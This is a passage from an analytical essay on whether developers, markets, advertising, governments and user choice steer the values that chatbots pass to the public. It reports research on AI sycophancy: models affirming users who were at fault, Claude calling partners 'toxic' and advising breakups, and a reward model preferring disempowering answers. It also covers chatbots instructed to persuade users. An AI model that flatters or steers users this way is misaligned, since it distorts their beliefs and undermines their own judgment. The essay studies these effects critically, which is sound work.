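Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found flattery across 11 models from American, Chinese and French developers, not just in one bad update. The models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these writers to be at fault, but the models sided with them in 51 percent of cases on average.

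The researchers then asked 800 Americans to discuss a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that either affirmed what they had done or disapproved of it. On scales from 1 to 7, those who got the affirming chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9 percent higher in quality, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again.

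No group talked to a neutral chatbot, because people tended to read neutral replies as mild approval. Some of the difference could therefore come from the disapproving chatbot making people doubt themselves. The study also measured whether people intended to come back, and people don't always do what they intend.

Real ratings also suggest this. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic and academic researchers, used software to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The researchers looked for what they call potential for disempowerment, meaning that a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's value judgments with the model's, or lead the user to act against their own values.

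Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. But about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software. In some of the relationship conversations, Claude called a user's partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user whether to leave. Users nearly always asked for these judgments and rarely argued with them.

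Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with at least moderate potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. The share was well below average when there were signs that users had acted against their own values, probably because those signs often included regret. Users' ratings can therefore correct a model, but mainly when users recognize the harm.

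These ratings don't prove that people prefer disempowering answers. Each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful reply. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't. The researchers separately used 360 artificial prompts to test a model that Anthropic had trained to score answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. It sometimes gave a higher score to the more disempowering answer, so adding good values to the scoring does not reliably solve the problem.

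Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to reduce sycophancy. That may be too pessimistic for some uses. A programmer whose chatbot praises broken code finds out when the program fails, and a company paying for thousands of accounts can compare rival models on real work. But the eldest child may never find out whether the advice was good, because nobody can see how the other choice would have turned out.

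### How flattery can divide the public

Profit-driven models can behave alike and still push people's views apart if they tend to agree with each user. In *Large Language Models are Echo Chambers*, Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues (2024) gave five early chatbots 333 opinions, some in favor and some against, adapted from tweets about abortion, atheism, climate change and feminism. The chatbots agreed about three times as often as they disagreed, with ratios from 1.6 to 6.2 for individual models. These models are now old, and a single reply reveals little about a long conversation, but the pattern fits later research on sycophancy.

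Gentzkow and Shapiro found that newspapers also adapt to their customers, but a newspaper prints one edition for its whole town, while a chatbot can adapt to each reader. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI acknowledged that no single default could suit 500 million weekly users, which is a reason to offer more personal versions.

The earlier equations can represent this kind of flattery. They described one group whose circumstances favored a career (+1) and another whose circumstances favored family duty (−1). There the developer's position, C, was the same for both. Now suppose that the assistant takes each user's own position, V, and multiplies it by k, so C = kV. A k of 1 means the assistant mirrors the user, and a higher k means it exaggerates the user's view. The first group comes to rest at

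V = w_learn/(w_learn + a(1 − k) + 2·w_soc).

With the same illustrative rates as before (w_learn = a = 0.10 and w_soc = 0.02), the results are:

| Assistant's position | First group's position, V | Gap between the groups |
|---|---|---|
| Always in the middle (k = 0) | 0.42 | 0.83 |
| The same as the user's (k = 1) | 0.71 | 1.43 |
| A fifth more extreme than the user's (k = 1.2) | 0.83 | 1.67 |

An assistant that mirrors its users' views leaves the gap as wide as it would have been without any pull from the developer, while one that exaggerates those views widens the gap. The public average stays at zero in every row, so a survey that reported only the average would not show the change.

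Flattery can also strengthen a shared tilt. Suppose the assistant's position is always 0.1 closer to the career end than its user's, so it moves as the user moves. The public average then settles at 0.10, compared with 0.05 if the assistant had stayed fixed at 0.1. A developer whose assistant stays close to its users' views can therefore still shift those views, as long as the assistant always leans slightly to the same side.

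Sycophancy may have such a tilt. Cheng and colleagues found that flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person in a conflict or consider their point of view. A flattering model will approve whether an eldest child wants to leave or stay, but either way the child may hear less about what the parents and siblings want. Flattery could thus divide people's attitudes while shifting their value priorities toward themselves.

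That would fit the shift toward personal goals that Rahman and colleagues found with three rival chatbots. But they did not measure flattery, so the link is only a possibility.

### Advertising in chatbots

Advertising gives developers another reason to keep people coming back. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that by August the ads were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year. In October the company extended them to 89 countries and reported that more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to its *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Zoltan's *Which AI Chatbots Show Ads?* (2026) compared the main products in early December.

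| Product | Advertising |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Below answers on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan |
| Microsoft Copilot | In chats, for signed-in users without Microsoft 365 |
| Google's AI answers in Search | Yes, though inside the answer only in English and in 12 countries |
| Gemini app | None yet, but Google has advertised for someone to add them |
| Meta AI | None in chats, but chats help target ads on Facebook and Instagram in most countries |
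| Claude | None, under a pledge from February 2026 |

OpenAI promises that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers and that it does not optimize for time spent in the product. It labels the ads and keeps them away from conversations about health, mental health and politics. Zoltan points out that nobody outside the company can verify that the ads leave the answers unchanged. NYU Stern's *OpenAI's New Business Model* asks how users could trust a model trained to earn advertising revenue. No evidence has emerged that OpenAI has trained a model to do this.

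Even if the promises hold, ads can still affect a decision. An eldest child who asks about a job abroad might see an ad for a relocation company or an international bank. Few companies make money when someone stays home to help a parent. ChatGPT's answer could be balanced while the ads below it mostly encouraged leaving. OpenAI's list of sensitive topics does not mention family decisions.

Ads could also make chatbots more cautious. Advertisers gave the three American television networks a reason not to offend large groups of viewers, and a developer with 100,000 advertisers may prefer bland answers on divisive subjects for the same reason. That would move the model's answers toward the middle, whereas trying to please each user moves them toward that user's views.

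Refusing ads does not remove the profit motive. Claude has no ads, but its users also gave higher ratings to the conversations that Anthropic's study flagged, and subscribers can leave a model that annoys them. Programmatic Spain's *Anthropic mantiene su rechazo a la publicidad* suggests that the company's stock-market listing and large financial commitments could also put pressure on its refusal to run ads.

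### What governments demand

China regulates chatbots' viewpoints directly. Its rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the state or harms national unity. Developers whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms.

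China's cybersecurity standards committee turned these rules into tests in a 2024 technical document. A developer needs at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and must show that the model refuses at least 95 percent of them. The developer also needs at least 500 questions that the model should answer, on subjects that include China's political system and history, and the model may refuse no more than 5 percent of those. A developer therefore can't satisfy the government by making its model refuse every political question. The model has to give acceptable answers to some of them, which may help explain why Chinese models both refuse questions and give slanted accounts.

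The US government has less power over what private companies publish, so it has used its position as a customer. In July 2025 President Trump signed the order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The order requires agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", and gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology that models should not favor. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. They can meet this rule's transparency requirement by disclosing documents such as the system prompt or specification.

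In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to put these standards into their contracts and gave them until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Some officials went further than the order. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded information from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta, complaining that chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism.

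OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political bias in late 2025. The timing suggests that they had the federal government in mind, but they also had other reasons to want models that customers from either party would trust.

Any strong effect of the order on the models the public uses should have appeared by June 2026, when the Washington Post tested them. The model behind ChatGPT still leaned strongly left in those tests, while Gemini usually gave both sides. Google may have been responding to the government, or to the ridicule it received in 2024 when its image generator changed the race of historical figures. Comparing results on the same test from before and after the order would help separate these explanations, but nobody has published such a comparison.

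The order has limits that could explain a weak effect. It covers only what agencies buy, so a developer could supply the government with one version and the public with another. It also targets judgments that developers build in deliberately, but a model's leaning could come from its training text instead. Neutrality is also hard to define. Buyl and colleagues cite philosophers who doubt that ideological neutrality is possible, and they warn that efforts to make models "unbiased" could become a political tool. The order gives some support to that warning because it demands neutrality while singling out one side's ideas.

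Differences between models from different countries don't clearly show government pressure, because some of them may come from what people write in each country's main language. Buyl and colleagues found that the differences between models from different regions generally resembled the differences between answers in those regions' main languages. The results for models from Russia were also mixed, as these models were relatively favorable both to figures who supported the United States and to figures who opposed it.

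Bladon and Bent's comparison is better evidence, because Alibaba's Qwen clearly favored China only after Alibaba trained it further. But that result doesn't show whether the change came from official pressure or the beliefs of Alibaba's staff.

### Whether markets and law leave leaders any room

Some people who think about AI's long-term effects argue that developers' personal values will matter little. Companies usually give customers what they want, and those that refuse tend to lose business to rivals. Laws also limit what any company can do. Markets and regulation already influence commercial chatbots, and on this view they will still do so as AI improves.

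The argument depends on AI advancing gradually across several companies. If one team suddenly built a system far ahead of all others, its intentions could matter enormously, but no team gets that opportunity if progress is gradual and rivals stay close behind. In that case, people who want AI to have good values should worry less about the character of someone like Sam Altman and more about market structure and law.

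Supporters of the argument accept that developers have some influence. Training a leading model costs so much that few companies can compete, a government might take over the work, and successful developers could become rich enough to gain political power.

That last concession could undermine the whole argument. Markets and laws constrain developers only while customers and governments have leverage over them. If AI systems come to do much of the work that gives states and other companies their power, the developers that control those systems may escape both constraints, and the past behavior of ordinary companies would then be a poor guide to theirs.

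Even if AI advances slowly, customers can punish developers only for changes they notice and care about. Few would give up a useful chatbot over a slight change in its values, just as few viewers left Sinclair's stations. When a change is too small to drive customers away, a developer's leaders can follow their own values or leave the decision to whoever writes the instructions for raters.

Even where the market controls a model's behavior, customers may not get what they would want on reflection. The users who rated disempowering conversations highly were getting what they liked at that moment. Markets will give AI its users' values only if clicks and subscriptions measure those values well, and the evidence on sycophancy is a strong reason to doubt that they do.

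### Why the cause matters for the remedy

None of the explanations fits every kind of behavior. Profit best explains how models treat their users, since models from rival companies flatter users and users reward it. It does not explain a leftward lean on American politics well, because a developer with customers in both parties has little commercial reason to favor one. Shared training text explains that lean better. Government influence is clearest where officials have written specific rules, as in China, and owners' influence is clearest on the few subjects they watch closely.

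Each cause calls for a different remedy:

- If an owner's ideology sets the direction, the public needs to know what instructions the owner has given, and staff or outside directors need the power to refuse them. A wider range of owners would also help.
- If profit sets it, changing the owner would achieve little, because the next one would face the same incentives. Developers would have to train on something better than immediate approval, and auditors could test for flattery before a launch.
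- If a government sets it, giving regulators more power over models' answers could make matters worse. Courts would have to limit what officials can demand, and developers would have to publish the demands they receive.
- If shared training text sets it, none of these measures would be enough. Developers would have to look for the tilt and decide whether to correct it.

A remedy for one cause can strengthen another. More competition would make it harder for an owner to impose unpopular views, but it would also make companies keener to flatter users. Protecting a developer from commercial pressure, for example by banning ads or putting a foundation in charge, would reduce the reward for flattery but give more influence to the beliefs of whoever runs it. A law that required balanced answers could restrain both owners and markets, but somebody in government would have to decide what counts as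 balanced.

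## Whether competition and user choice prevent steering

The steering argument assumes that the public has only weak means of correcting a developer. Competition and user choice are the most direct reply, because they could give the public stronger ones. If users chose which models to consult and how those models behaved, nobody in government would have to decide what counts as balanced.

### The case for competition

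An eldest child who dislikes how ChatGPT talks about family duty can move to Claude or Gemini, tell ChatGPT to give the parents' needs equal weight, ask several models and compare their answers, or download an open-weight model and run it at home.

A few attentive users can protect the rest if a developer can't tell which users would leave over a slant. American newspapers faced this kind of pressure, since a slant that didn't suit their readers would have reduced their profits.

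*The importance of AI character* (MacAskill and Davidson, 2026) presents this reply as the main objection to its view that an AI model's character, meaning its stable tendencies in situations that call for moral judgment, will greatly affect society. The objection is that two forces leave developers little say over that effect. Competition for customers, public approval and power pushes developers toward either a narrow range of characters or models that each customer can adjust. People's instructions then limit how a model's character affects what it does. Users can also ignore its advice, divide a task into harmless-looking parts, change the system prompt or retrain the model.

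In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) prove a mathematical version of this reply. In their model, every developer wants to push a user toward actions that suit the developer. In one variant, the user tries all the assistants and keeps the most helpful one. The user is safe if some weighted sum of the developers' goals, with no negative weights, is close to the user's own. For example, several drug companies might each offer doctors an assistant designed to help patients recover but also to favor the company's own drugs. A sale for one company is a lost sale for another, so averaging their goals cancels the commercial interests and leaves the goal of helping patients recover.

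The same condition can apply to the eldest child, who in this example cares equally about career and family. One developer's assistant gives them weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and a rival's gives them 0.3 and 0.7. Counting the first at 40 percent and the second at 60 percent reproduces the child's priorities:

career: 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.5

family: 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.5

The child doesn't have to calculate this sum. Suppose both assistants gave worse advice than a loyal assistant with the same information could give. Better advice would serve the child's goals, so it would also raise the weighted sum of the developers' goals. At least one developer would then gain by offering it, and the child would switch to that developer, so the bad advice couldn't last. But if the rival's weights were 0.6 and 0.4, every possible combination of the developers' goals would favor career by at least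 1.5 to 1, and the proof would no longer rule out bad advice.

Collina and colleagues tested how easily the condition holds by having AI personas judge 1,000 ethical scenarios. They created up to 100 personas by rewording one set of instructions, and the original set represented a human's values. The best weighted combination of personas matched the original much more closely than any single persona did. However, the reworded personas probably differ from the original in various directions, whereas real developers could all depart from a person's values in the same direction. Combinations also did better when the researchers compared models' survey answers with those of real people.

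The proof also takes the user's goals as fixed and measures advice against them, so it can't rule out steering, in which a developer changes those goals. And it assumes that users can tell which assistant serves them best, which is much easier for computer code than for a decision about aging parents.

### Testing MacAskill and Davidson's answers

MacAskill and Davidson accept that competition and user choice considerably narrow developers' influence. In Forethought's *AI character is a big deal*, the web version of their paper, they write that the objection has "real force", but they give four reasons why developers still have choices that matter.

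Their first reason is that the constraints are loose. Companies with very different cultures can all succeed, and Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok already behave differently. This shows that the market tolerates several kinds of character, but it also weakens their argument, because a user who dislikes one model can pick another. MacAskill and Davidson are more convincing about people who don't yet know what they want, because competition can't enforce a preference that users don't have. Someone who asks an AI model how to vote may have only weak views, even about how to think the question through, and might be happy with many different answers.

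They also expect the constraints to loosen. A few leading companies may copy one another, or one may pull ahead, and AI may change too fast for the market to eliminate choices that only slightly reduce profits. The evidence for this forecast is mixed so far. Visits to chatbot websites have become less concentrated since early 2025, but the top three sites still receive nearly all of them.

Developers can make some important changes to a model without losing many users. MacAskill and Davidson suggest that users might be mildly annoyed by a model that encourages them to reflect on their values, but not enough to switch. Television provides some evidence for this, since few viewers left Sinclair's newly acquired stations when their political coverage moved to the right. Developers also learn little from the market about how a model should handle rare events such as a constitutional crisis.

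MacAskill and Davidson make this point to show that developers can do good at little commercial cost, but a developer could use the same freedom to do harm, or could shift users' values without meaning to. The point is therefore their best answer to the claim that competition prevents steering. They may underestimate the commercial cost of improvements, though. People in the experiment by Cheng and colleagues preferred a chatbot that affirmed them to one that disapproved, so a developer whose model often questions users could lose some of them. Competition may therefore discourage honest disagreement, which users notice, while doing little to prevent a tilt they don't notice.

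Path-dependence means that early choices affect which later ones are possible. People used to obedient assistants may come to see AI as a tool that should help with anything legal, while people used to assistants with ethical limits may be shocked by one without them. Developers would then build what the public had learned to expect. Habits inside companies, existing training data and the use of each generation of AI to build the next could also preserve early choices.

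If this is right, it undermines the argument that competition prevents steering, because developers would have partly shaped the preferences that are supposed to constrain them. But MacAskill and Davidson offer little evidence that early expectations last. They cite past changes in attitudes to nuclear power, the pesticide DDT and facial recognition to show that opinion is malleable, but those changes could equally show that the public can abandon its first impressions. Better evidence comes from the Italian towns that got Berlusconi's channels early, where a few extra years of viewing affected votes for decades.

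Their last answer is about smoothing the transition to more powerful AI. For example, governments will eventually demand that AI models not help to overthrow them. MacAskill and Davidson want developers to work out such limits in advance with "a broad coalition of those with hard power", and ideally to let outsiders verify that models keep to them. This could prevent a dangerous confrontation, but it does little to answer the objection, because it accepts that outside forces will constrain developers and tries to prepare for them. Ordinary users are also not guaranteed a place in such a coalition, and an agreement between companies and governments could leave the public with less influence over a model's values than it has now.

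### Noticing a slant

Most users of slanted writing assistants in the earlier experiments didn't notice the bias, and people who noticed a slanted chatbot's bias were swayed as much as those who didn't. But the people who noticed may have differed from the rest in other ways. Three experiments from 2026 avoided this problem by warning randomly chosen participants before they talked to a chatbot.

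*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) studied 2,144 Americans who held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT, which had instructions to argue truthfully for the economists' view. Before the conversation, one group saw no warning, and a second read that AI systems can be biased despite efforts to make them balanced. The other two groups read that ChatGPT's training text leaned toward the party they opposed. One of these two also read facts about Sam Altman's political donations and statements, and saw a photograph of him with either Donald Trump or the Democrat Nancy Pelosi.

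Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 among people who saw no warning. It fell by 0.93 points with the lighter party warning (23 percent less) and by 0.86 points with the stronger one (28 percent less). The general notice about bias had no detectable effect. Without a warning, 34 percent of people fully reversed their view, compared with 22 percent with the stronger party warning. People who read the stronger warning also wrote more and argued more, which suggests that they resisted the arguments instead of ignoring them.

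This is good evidence that users can resist a chatbot's influence, but not that they resist it when they should. The chatbot's arguments were meant to correct what economists regard as errors, and the warnings made them less effective. Republicans read that the model leaned left and Democrats read that it leaned right, and the researchers found no clear difference in how well the warning worked on the two parties. A politician or a rival company could use similar warnings to stop people listening to a fair model.

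A warning that didn't mention party worked better in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), which reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. The warning told participants that AI models can make honest mistakes, but can also be prompted to persuade or manipulate people, and may present only one side. Participants then talked to a model instructed to change their views on housing policy or another political question. Across the two experiments, warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48 percent and did not significantly reduce their general trust in AI. Telling people which side the model would argue for added no detectable protection.

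The warning may have prevented more than 48 percent of the real persuasion. The model usually argued against a participant's starting position, so some of the measured change would have happened anyway as people drifted toward the middle. If a warning can't prevent that drift, it must have prevented a larger share of the remaining change.

The two general warnings may have had different effects because one described bias as a flaw that companies try to fix, while the other suggested a possible motive. The topics and the models' instructions also differed, so only a direct comparison of the wordings could show whether the wording explains the difference.

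People have less protection in everyday use than they had in these experiments. Participants read the warnings just before talking to a model that had been instructed to persuade them, and gave their answers right afterward. Someone who saw a notice months ago may have forgotten it. A warning about manipulation also doesn't describe a response that unintentionally favors one side, such as one that spends four paragraphs on the career and one on the parents. And the developer controls the screen where any regular warning would appear.

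### Finding a model that differs

Switching models helps only if the new model leans a different way. Grok and one of OpenAI's models mostly picked opposing parties' candidates in the 2026 midterms, so users can find differences on party politics. But ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all shifted people toward personal goals in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, and models from three countries mostly tilted the posts they edited in similar directions. Several firms whose models lean the same way can move the public as far as a monopoly can. Users may therefore have the most choice between models on candidates and the least on value priorities, which are harder to notice and affect more of a person's decisions.

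Competition may also serve some groups worse than others. In a second paper, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) compared the survey answers of demographic groups with those of language models. Adding more models made it easier to match the groups' views with a weighted combination of the models' answers, but some groups remained harder to match. People whose values are far from every developer's have the least to gain from choosing among models.

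Few people seem to consult all the leading models. An estimated 29 million people use all three of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which is about 6 percent of ChatGPT's users in the same data. That figure leaves out people who use only two of them, but it includes people who use one model for code and another for pictures and never compare the models' advice.

In *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026) propose sparing users the effort by having a chatbot present several personas with different perspectives at once. An eldest child might see a career adviser's answer next to one from someone who cares for a parent. This could make it obvious that a question has more than one reasonable answer. However, one model would typically write for all the personas, so they could share a bias, and the developer might decide which personas appear. Ghosh and colleagues call for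 more studies of how real users respond.

### What users lose by leaving

A chatbot that remembers its user is harder to replace. Yildirim (2026) explains in *AI Chatbots Are Building an ‘Algorithmic Self-Portrait’ of You* that systems such as ChatGPT can build a detailed profile from past conversations, through processes that users can't always see. The more someone uses such a chatbot, therefore, the more they tend to lose in time, data or quality by moving to a rival.

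Stanger goes further and claims that users can't move this accumulated context to a rival at all, which was no longer true when the claim appeared in September 2026. In July, *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information* (Shanklin, 2026) had described the move as simple for people who know where to look. Most major chatbots let users download their conversations, according to *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026). Google and Meta accept chat files from other services, and Claude accepts a summary of the previous chatbot's memory. Google's *ICYMI* (2026) advertises a tool that imports both chat files and AI-written summaries into Gemini.

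Switching assistants still takes some work. *A turning point for AI portability* (2026), by the Data Transfer Initiative, which promotes moving personal data between services, points out that companies seldom send the data directly to one another. Users usually have to download and upload it themselves. A summary may also leave out details that made the old assistant useful.

A less obvious drawback of taking the memory along is that some of the first developer's influence comes with it. Suppose a year of conversations with the old chatbot has made the eldest child care more about career. The old chatbot's summary will describe a career-minded person, and the new chatbot will adapt its advice to that description.

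DTI reports that people have begun to choose AI services for their values instead of their performance, sometimes in sudden reactions to news. DiGiuseppe and Robison mention QuitGPT, a movement among left-wing organizers that they link to political donations by AI companies and executives. Developers have reason to fear such campaigns, but the campaigns respond to news about a company's politics, and a slight tilt in the family advice its AI gives is unlikely to make the news.

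Users can also keep the same assistant and change its instructions. *Which AI assistant?* (Vonk, 2026) reports that ChatGPT allows 1,500 characters of standing instructions on its free plan and 5,000 on paid plans. That is plenty of room to ask the model to consider the whole family in every answer, but the user first has to suspect that the default gives the family too little weight. Vonk's example, which asks for plain writing without dashes, corrects a fault that anyone can see.

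The share of users who change a chatbot's default values is not publicly known, but evidence from other products suggests that it is small. In the feed experiment on X, for example, most participants had stayed with the default feed, though some probably did so because they preferred it.

### Open-weight models as a way out

Downloading an open-weight model gives users more independence than switching companies does. The developer can't alter the downloaded copy, raise its price or withdraw it. Users who run it at home also don't have to send private conversations to a company. The necessary hardware is becoming more common. Stanger describes a new laptop chip that can run a model with 120 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

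Stanger points out that an assistant can run on the user's own computer and still follow permissions that its vendor wrote and can revise. To escape that control, a user needs to be able to change both the model and the software around it.

A downloaded model also comes with its developer's values. In tests by Bladon and Bent, only the chat version of Alibaba's Qwen clearly favored China, so a company that downloads that version gets the results of Alibaba's training choices. A company that starts from the base version has to do the further training itself and choose which values to reward.

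Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's model to remove Chinese censorship. Its users then depended on Perplexity's judgment of what to correct instead of DeepSeek's treatment of Chinese politics. Retraining to fix a known problem may also leave unnoticed biases in place, such as one toward career over family. When an American company builds a product on a Chinese model, its customers may not know which model they are using. For most people, then, open-weight models change which company does the steering or divide it between two companies.

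This division still limits any one developer's power. Many companies and volunteers can adapt the same model in different ways, and researchers can test it without asking permission. MacAskill and Davidson note that this option depends on open-weight models staying nearly as capable as the best models. It could also depend on public attitudes, since people might come to condemn companies that let users train away a model's ethical limits.

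In their second paper, Collina and colleagues identify a different weakness, treating an open-weight model as one that has to respond to everyone by the same rules. In one example, a user scores 1 for making the right choice and two-thirds for playing safe, and the developer is happy to share the information that identifies the right choice. A second user then arrives whom the developer wants to play safe. The developer can't inform one without informing the other, so it tells neither, and the first user's score falls from 1 to two-thirds. This result is less worrying for actual open-weight models because the people who download them can modify them, though someone who lacks the skill or money to do so is closer to the situation in the example.

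### Choosing a like-minded model

Even well-informed users with cheap alternatives might not choose a model that challenges them. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) examined this in two experiments with 705 Americans. The experiments used a left-leaning and a right-leaning fact-checking chatbot, built on the same OpenAI model but given different news sources and political instructions. In one experiment, participants used both chatbots. In the other, they chose one after seeing examples of each chatbot's sources.

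Among participants who could pick their chatbot, 89 percent of liberals chose the left-leaning one, while 64 percent of conservatives and only a quarter of moderates chose the right-leaning one. Besides politics, participants may also have considered which list of news outlets was more reliable.

Participants rated their trust in political headlines on a five-point scale before and after asking a chatbot about them. The table shows the average change.

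| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | People who used both chatbots | People who chose one |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Correct | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | Wrong | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False | Correct | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | Wrong | +0.45 | +0.27 |

People followed wrong verdicts as well as correct ones, and a chatbot's politics made little difference to how much they trusted its verdicts. This seems to conflict with the finding that people are persuaded less when warned that a model favors the other side. One likely reason is that a list of news outlets signals a chatbot's politics less strongly than an explicit warning does. People may also accept a cited fact-check more readily than an argument about economic policy.

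The chatbots were right about most headlines, so following them usually helped. But most liberals and conservatives chose a like-minded source, and choosing it didn't stop them from believing its mistakes. This suggests that choice may not make people's judgment more independent. If users also prefer models that flatter them, competition will give them more flattery without making them more independent.

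### Personalization

A developer can adapt its model to each user, so people can get different values without switching developers. In the mathematical analysis by Collina and colleagues, this makes competition work better because developers can compete for each user separately. They no longer have to withhold information from one person because of how another might use it. New users with unusual goals also can't worsen the results for everyone else.

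Personalization also weakens a developer's common pull on the public, as the equations of Tomašev and colleagues showed. However, an assistant that has learned its user's old values can make the user slower to adapt when circumstances change. Suppose the eldest child's parents fall ill, and the position that best suits the child moves from career (+1) to family duty (−1). The same equations give the time the child takes to move halfway to the new position, if the developer adds no values of its own and other people have no influence. The assistant's pull on the child is α = 0.20, and experience draws the child at a rate of 0.10.

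| Assistant | Steps for the child to get halfway |
|---|---|
| None | 7 |
| Adjusts quickly (λ = 0.20) | 13 |
| Adjusts slowly (λ = 0.05) | 26 |

An assistant that relies on old memories is like the slow assistant in the table. Letting users inspect and delete those memories could shorten the delay, but only for users who realize that the chatbot's advice is based on outdated information about them.

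Personalization also removes the protection that attentive users give to everyone else. A newspaper couldn't print a fair edition for careful readers and a slanted one for the rest. A developer that knows its users well could give balanced answers to people who compare models and complain, and profitably slanted answers to people who never check. The proof by Collina and colleagues avoids this problem by assuming that every user compares the assistants and picks the best, but the users most exposed to steering are probably those who don't.

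## Whether developers should try to improve public reasoning

Most users will probably never test a chatbot for slant, so its default behavior may influence them whether or not the developer wants it to. Some writers believe this influence could make the public better informed and more reasonable. If they are right, developers have to decide whether to pursue that result, and how.

### Chatbots as a return to expert opinion

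In March 2026 the philosopher Dan Williams argued in the essay *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion* that social media had moved influence from experts and established media to ordinary people, and that language models would partly reverse this shift. *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (Roper, 2026) quotes Williams's description of the models as "a technocratising force". Part of the reason is that people often find experts condescending, but a chatbot can explain the same expert opinion without making anyone feel looked down on.

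According to the news site Hvylya, Williams sees chatbots as an accidental version of a plan by the American journalist Walter Lippmann. About a century ago, Lippmann proposed "intelligence bureaus" that would gather facts by scientific methods and explain them to citizens and officials.

The journalist Dylan Matthews makes a related argument in *Pro-social media*. Some media, such as the printing press, expose people to more conflicting accounts of the world and make their views of reality more different. Others, such as network television, make those views more alike. In the mid-1960s, 90 percent of American televisions in use at dinnertime were showing one of the three network newscasts.

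Matthews thinks chatbots belong in the same category as the newscasts. After an immigration officer shot and killed a driver, Renee Good, in Minneapolis, X users asked Grok whether she had been trying to run the officer over. Grok answered that she had not, an answer that many of the conservatives in the discussion did not want. Matthews found that Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini gave similar answers.

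Kotran (2026), in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*, adds a commercial reason for optimism. Developers' most important customers are businesses, and lawyers and bankers need accurate answers. But this pressure may do little to improve answers to personal questions, where users often can't tell good advice from bad. Matthews also worries that flattery could make people's experiences of AI diverge, but expects this to affect only a minority of users.

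### Burn-Murdoch's simulated users

John Burn-Murdoch, a journalist at the Financial Times, tested the theory in *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, published the same month as Williams's essay. He used answers from tens of thousands of Americans to questions about policy and society. The answers came from the Cooperative Election Study, a large academic survey, according to Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026).

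No real users took part. James Rosen-Birch, a critic writing for UnHerd (2026), explains that Burn-Murdoch had language models play the users, and gave half of them beliefs based on the survey. The simulated users then discussed politics with leading chatbots. Burn-Murdoch calculated each user's new opinion as

0.8 × user's original opinion + 0.2 × chatbot's answer.

All the chatbots moved users away from the most extreme positions. Grok drew them toward the center-right, while OpenAI's GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek drew them toward the center-left by similar amounts. This remained true when the chatbots knew a user's politics. The chatbots also almost never agreed that elections had been rigged or that vaccines cause autism.

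The formula itself guarantees much of this result. Suppose opinions run from −1 (far left) to +1 (far right), and one user starts at each end. The numbers below are invented.

| Chatbot's answers | Left-wing user afterward | Right-wing user afterward | Gap (2.00 before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to both users | −0.80 | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| +1 to both users | −0.60 | 1.00 | 1.60 |
| −0.8 to the first, +0.8 to the second | −0.96 | 0.96 | 1.92 |

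Under this formula, a far-right chatbot narrows the gap exactly as much as a centrist one, because any chatbot that gives everyone the same answer brings them closer together. Even a chatbot that mostly flatters each side narrows the gap a little. The simulation is therefore useful evidence about what chatbots say, but it can't show that they make people less polarized.

The 20 percent weight is also doubtful. Burn-Murdoch based it on the British persuasion experiments, but Rosen-Birch points out that the models in those experiments were told to persuade. The experiments' results don't justify assuming that every user moves a fifth of the way toward an ordinary chatbot's answer.

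The results also depend on the choice of survey questions. From Arse to Elbow's *Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026), a blog post critical of the theory, argues that the questions exaggerated party differences, so that the "far left" position was roughly Barack Obama's. If so, some of the apparent moderation would have been a shift away from mainstream Democratic views.

### Arguing people out of conspiracy theories

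Experiments with real people provide better evidence that chatbots can correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked more than 2,000 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. Participants then discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which was instructed to argue against it. Their belief fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

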